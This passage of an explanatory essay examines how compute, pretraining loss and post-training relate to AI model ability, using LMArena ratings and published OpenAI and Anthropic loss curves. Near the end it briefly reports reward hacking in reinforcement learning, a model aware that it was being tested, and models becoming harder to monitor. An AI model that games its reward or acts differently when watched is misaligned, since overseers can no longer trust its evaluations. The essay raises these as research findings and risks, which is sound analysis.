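A developer can also raise its rating by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that LMArena let a small group of companies test several models privately, and that Meta, Google and Amazon were among those that benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site confirmed that the practice helps even when the versions are identical and the gain is entirely due to chance. A developer with less compute could gain more from this than GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o in any of OpenAI's three categories.

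Elo also assumes, for game players as well as chatbots, that competitors can be placed on a single line from worst to best. People's preferences may not fit such a ranking. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Elo would give all three the same rating and predict a 50% win rate for every pair. Combining results also depends on this assumption. If testers prefer GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o 57% of the time, and GPT-4o to GPT-4 by the same margin, Elo predicts that they will prefer GPT-4.5 to GPT-4 64% of the time. If their preferences are inconsistent, the real figure could be quite different.

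Post-training may matter more than any of these. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the post-training techniques behind reasoning models let developers match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. This tenfold reduction is a rough figure and varies between benchmarks, but it is as large as the whole compute advantage in the running example. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and still did better on many useful tasks. Developers can also train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, so a company with less compute could do particularly well in chatbot comparisons.

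### LMArena ratings and compute

Before LMArena existed, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) plotted chatbots' Elo ratings, based on crowdworkers' choices, against model size. Larger models generally had higher ratings, but training on human feedback also raised the rating of a model of a given size. Size therefore explained only part of the difference in ratings, even though all the models came from Anthropic.

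Comparing two OpenAI models on LMArena gives a rough estimate of k. The 2025 study of commonsense knowledge lists GPT-3.5 at 1,224 and a January 2024 version of GPT-4 at 1,314, a gap of 90 points, or a 63% win rate. Epoch AI says that OpenAI has historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole generation. If the half-generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was a tenfold increase, k is about 0.22, close to the figure for GPT-4.5 on professional queries. But this estimate again attributes to compute all the gains from better data and methods between the two models.

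Ameli and colleagues compared training compute with their own Arena-based scores for 27 models and found a correlation of 0.77, so compute accounts for about 59% of the variation. Their scores use a different scale from Elo, and the correlation does not separate the effect of compute from that of better methods.

The 200 models that LLM Reference tracked in late 2026 had ratings in a fairly narrow range, from 953 to 1,528. That 575-point gap is only slightly larger than the gain from tenfold compute in Hex, although the models differ in age and training methods as well as compute.

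No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to give a clean estimate of how many LMArena points a model gains from ten times the compute. To measure this, a developer would have to train several models with one recipe at different compute budgets, give them the same post-training, and have the same people compare them on the same prompts.

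## OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves: equal loss, unequal ability

Every loss in the running example comes from a fitted law, because leading developers kept their models' losses secret. On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5, and on 4 December Jared Kaplan replied with those of Anthropic's models. Many of these models also have scores on a common index of ability, so outsiders can now check both steps of the calculation on frontier models.

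### What each company measured

OpenAI tested its base models, which have only been pretrained, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 nats per token and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, gives losses of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a November model that OpenAI had not released. These losses are far below the 1.9 nats of the running example because code is much easier to predict than most prose.

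Anthropic's losses look lower still. 机器之心 lists 0.313 for Claude 1, from March 2023, and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model in late 2026. Taken literally, the first figure would mean that Claude 1 predicted text better than any model OpenAI has trained since.

Kaplan warns that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Davidmanheim (2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*) adds that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into many more tokens per word, which spreads the same total loss over more tokens. Tokenizers alone are unlikely to explain the difference in reported loss, though. If Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra predict text equally well, Anthropic's tokenizer would have to produce 3.2 times as many tokens as OpenAI's for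 the same text.

Percentage changes cancel out the units if the two companies' units differ only by a constant factor. Between March 2023 and November 2026, the loss of OpenAI's released models fell by 16% and that of Anthropic's fell by 24%. This does not necessarily mean that Anthropic's pretraining improved faster, because loss can fall by a larger percentage on text where the floor, the loss that no model can eliminate, is a smaller share of the total. Nobody outside the companies knows either floor.

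### Equal loss, rising scores

Anthropic rated both companies' models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says this version combines internal and external benchmarks on one scale with the same kind of statistical model that Epoch AI uses. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks (long jobs that a model does by itself), while mathematics drives the upper end of Epoch AI's index.

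Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which gives Claude an advantage. Comparing models from the same company avoids this problem:

| Model | Loss on its developer's own test | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
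| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The differences between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 match what the two-step method would predict. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 nats lower and its score is 10 points higher, and testers modestly preferred its answers. Its loss is also 0.034 nats lower than that of GPT-4, which used about a tenth as much compute. In the running example, a tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 0.032 nats. Within the Llama families, the same increase raised scores on Epoch AI's index by 9 to 11 points. The close agreement is partly luck, because the running example concerns general text and GPT-4.5 also used newer methods.

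The reasoning models don't fit the pattern. A straight line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 rises by 3.6 index points for every 0.01-nat reduction in loss. It predicts a score of about 128 for o3, 21 points too low. It also predicts that GPT-4.5 will outscore o3, but GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower. If Anthropic's index has roughly the same spacing as Epoch AI's, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 correspond to 100 to 300 times the compute.

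Scores rose 10.5 points across the three Sonnet models Anthropic released between June 2024 and February 2025, with no visible change in loss. Most of the gain, 7.6 points, came with Claude 3.7, Anthropic's first model with an extended thinking mode. So a developer could make up for a tenfold compute disadvantage in eight months without improving its base model, if its rival did not improve either.

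### How reinforcement learning raises scores

In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model checks the results, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

Suppose a base model can produce the reasoning that solves a problem, but does so in only one attempt out of ten. Reinforcement learning might raise its success rate to nine in ten, but the published loss would stay the same because OpenAI and Anthropic report the loss of the base model. Measuring the loss again after reinforcement learning would not capture the gain either, because loss measures how well a model predicts existing text, while reinforcement learning improves the text the model writes itself.

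Reasoning models also write a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model may use thousands of tokens to work out one result, but when its loss is measured, it must give a probability for each next token immediately. overfeed.news cites OpenAI's statement that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity.

This kind of training took little compute at first. In a 2025 essay written with a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-high, a version of o1 that thinks for longer. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1-high on GPT-4o and that the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining.

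After correction for guessing, the GPQA Diamond gain is 1.6 units of log-odds. Each tenfold increase in pretraining compute had been adding about one unit on the same benchmark, so the same gain would have taken roughly 40 times the pretraining compute. Part of the gain comes from the longer thinking, which uses compute each time the model answers a question and doesn't count toward the training total.

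DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a similar case whose compute use is better documented. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model.

The method needs a good base model because it can only reinforce what the model sometimes gets right. This fits Kaplan's view, which Faisal quotes, that loss tends to set a lower bound on ability but not an upper one.

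### What loss still predicts

The o3 comparison is an extreme case, because it sets a reasoning model against models without such training. All the leading developers now use reinforcement learning heavily, and among their recent models loss is more informative. The losses and scores below, for Claude models from 2026, come from 机器之心. The article dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gives its release date as 9 November, which the table follows:

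| Model | Month | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

In 20 of the 21 pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. In the other pair, the August internal model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower.

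Dates predict the ranking almost as well. The later model scores higher in 17 of the 18 pairs from different months. Newer models have had both better pretraining and better post-training, so the table as a whole cannot show which matters more.

Comparing models from the same month helps to separate the two. In each of the three months with two models, the one with the lower loss scored higher, by 1.2, 4.4 and 6.9 points. The gap averaged 3.7 points per 0.01 difference in loss. From June to November, scores rose 6.6 points per 0.01 drop in loss, so a little over half of the rise appears to come from lower loss. Three pairs are very little evidence, and the internal models may have had newer post-training than the models Anthropic released in the same month.

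Ivanov found a similar split in a larger sample of 19 open reasoning models, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. A linear function of the release date and the base model's loss, corrected for tokenizers, accounted for 90% of the variation in scores on Epoch AI's index. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year.

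OpenAI gained 22 points in about a year at almost constant loss, more than three times Ivanov's rate of about 7 points a year. Ivanov's sample includes only reasoning models, so it leaves out the jump that came when developers first adopted reasoning. The lower rate is probably the better guide for comparing two rivals that both have mature reinforcement learning. At that rate, a one-year lead in post-training would add about 7 points, less than the 9 to 11 points from ten times the compute but more than the 4 to 5 from three times.

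### A sevenfold acceleration

OpenAI's series also tests the first step, from compute to loss. The evaluation group METR fitted two straight segments to the series. Cotra and Denain report that loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit uses only about a dozen models, and 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speedup as roughly 4 to 10 times.

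More compute cannot be the main cause. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.12 nats in nine months. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 and lowered loss by 0.034 nats, so a fall of 0.12 nats would take more than 2,000 times the compute, and even more as loss approached its floor. Even if tenfold compute lowered loss by twice as much, OpenAI would have needed over 50 times the compute in nine months.

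OpenAI must therefore have improved its training methods or data, unless the test exaggerates the progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured how quickly published methods and data had been improving. It paired typical open training recipes with typical public datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed for a given benchmark result by a factor of 12.0, and better models had cut it by a factor of 3.7.

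If the two factors multiply, efficiency improved about 44-fold over six years, or less than a doubling each year. At that pace, replacing a 2,000-fold increase in compute would take about twelve years. Improvements can be worth more at larger scales, and OpenAI has unpublished methods, but the accelerated pace is still much faster than that of earlier public progress.

One reason may be that OpenAI had a lot of catching up to do in pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, its base models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of its progress in that period came from post-training. If OpenAI then applied several years of pretraining improvements within a few months, its loss would fall unusually fast for a while.

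Anthropic's figures are consistent with this explanation because they show no comparable break. The losses 机器之心 lists for Anthropic fell by about 7% a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, in April 2026, and by about 9% a year from then to the release of Fable 5.2 in November, although 机器之心 describes the curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. The second rate is 18% if the end point is the November internal model instead. OpenAI's rate of decline rose from about 2% a year to about 19%. Much of the sevenfold figure therefore comes from OpenAI's slow earlier progress.

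The test may also favour newer models. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that OpenAI measured loss on code at a time when developers were training their models on more code. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape of the curve is an artefact but says OpenAI admits that the amount of held-out text is small. Patel and Han avoided the problem by judging their models on benchmarks instead of loss.

Ivanov offers some evidence against Ord's explanation. Among open models, losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture correlated strongly, and the choice among them made little difference to the analysis. But none of these models came from OpenAI, whose training data could have become more like its own code without becoming equally similar to the public code in Ivanov's tests.

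METR found no equally large acceleration in ability, according to 机器之心. The index scores are another reason not to rule out Ord's explanation. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.141 nats and its score on Anthropic's index rose from 149 to 176.4. That is 1.9 points for each 0.01 nats, about half the rate between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI was also improving its reinforcement learning. Training data closer to the test would lower loss without adding much ability, but a flatter relation between loss and ability at these levels would produce the same pattern.

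Ability had already sped up once without a matching drop in loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was almost flat for most of that period.

Additional data could distinguish between the explanations. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, and losses on other kinds of text would be just as useful:

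| Main cause | Loss plotted against compute | Loss on unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | New models stay on the old curve | Also falls |
| Better algorithms | New models are below the old curve | Also falls |
| Better data in general | New models are below the old curve | Falls on most texts |
| Data closer to the test | New models are below the old curve | Hardly changes |

To separate the effect of algorithms from that of data, OpenAI could train small models with an old recipe on new data and with a new recipe on old data, as Patel and Han did with public recipes and data. Without such results, we cannot estimate a compute exponent from the 2026 losses. Someone who inferred compute from loss, assuming a constant recipe, would conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra used thousands of times as much compute as GPT-4.5.

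### Errors in the compute ratio

The calculation begins with a compute ratio, which outsiders usually have to estimate. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. 机器之心 quotes another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as saying that many of these models took far less.

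In the running example, the stronger developer has 10^26 FLOP when its advantage is tenfold, so the example's range includes some of the best models of 2026. GPT-4.5 probably used more than 10^26 FLOP (estimates run from 1.2×10^26 to 5.7×10^26) and scored 137 on Anthropic's index, while every Claude model in the 2026 table scores at least 169.9. A model with less training compute can therefore be more than 30 points ahead of an earlier model from another developer.

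Outsiders' overestimates of compute cancel in the ratio only if they are too high by the same factor for every developer. If two rivals each trained with 5×10^25 FLOP, and outsiders got one figure right but put the other at 1.5×10^26, they would infer a threefold advantage that does not exist.

Errors in both directions add up too. Suppose each estimate has a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the truth, and the two errors are independent. The ratio is then uncertain by a factor of 4.7. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, and the weaker developer at 10^25 FLOP, this gives:

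| Estimated ratio | 95% range for the true ratio | Range for the loss gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 to 14 | −0.008 to 0.036 |
| 10 | 2.1 to 47 | 0.012 to 0.047 |

For the threefold case, the range includes zero, so the supposedly weaker developer could have more compute. Switching between the original and corrected Chinchilla constants changes the tenfold gap by about a third of the width of either range. Better information about compute would therefore improve an outsider's forecast more than a better scaling law would.

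Even an accurate FLOP total depends on what it includes. Epoch AI adds pretraining and post-training together but leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic text. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. In distillation, a small model learns from the output probabilities of a larger one, and the small model's total usually excludes the compute used to train its teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute.

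In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training cannot keep growing that fast for long, because it would soon take up the whole compute budget. But as its share rises, the ratio of the two developers' pretraining compute covers less of the total compute they used for training.

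Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A developer needs it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as for its final training run. A company with ten times as many chips as its rival might therefore use the same amount of compute for its final run and use the rest to find a better training method. The compute ratio between the two models would then be one, despite the company's real advantage.

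### Loss as a single measure

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. The argument for using loss is that it reflects, in one number, everything a model has learned about predicting text, and that it does not saturate as benchmarks do. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and it can be a warning sign of abilities that nobody has yet designed a test for.

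In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki says that surprising new abilities emerge mainly as models get better at compressing text, and he expects more at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's models began producing breakthroughs in mathematics at about 0.76. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 nats a year, OpenAI's internal models will reach about 0.70 in two or three months and 0.68 in about four.

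Pachocki does not know what those abilities will be. Mowshowitz records a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A lower loss can therefore indicate that a model is likely to be more capable, but not what it will be able to do, which people comparing two developers often need to know.

Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. But if Ivanov's results also hold for the leading closed models, such a limit could roughly halve the rate of progress.

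A limit could also push developers towards small base models with very intensive reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a scoring mistake in one of them can train a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. In an automated audit of four Claude models from the same generation, misbehaviour scores fell as the base models became stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested. Stronger base models can also do more without a visible chain of thought, which makes them harder to monitor.

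The remaining objection is that developers could easily make their losses look worse. 机器之心 lists several methods that, according to Kaplan, would not harm the finished product, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or adding a second training objective. Customers never see the base model's loss, so raising it would barely hurt a company. To lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but can be as capable as any other.

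Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate than loss, but agrees that a developer could deliberately raise its loss on a particular dataset. If loss were used to judge who is ahead, companies would want to lower it instead, and they could do so by training on text that resembles the test. Ivanov's method makes this harder because all the test text dates from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Two rivals could test their models on new text from outside both companies and report the loss per byte, which would give the first direct measurement of the loss gap between them.
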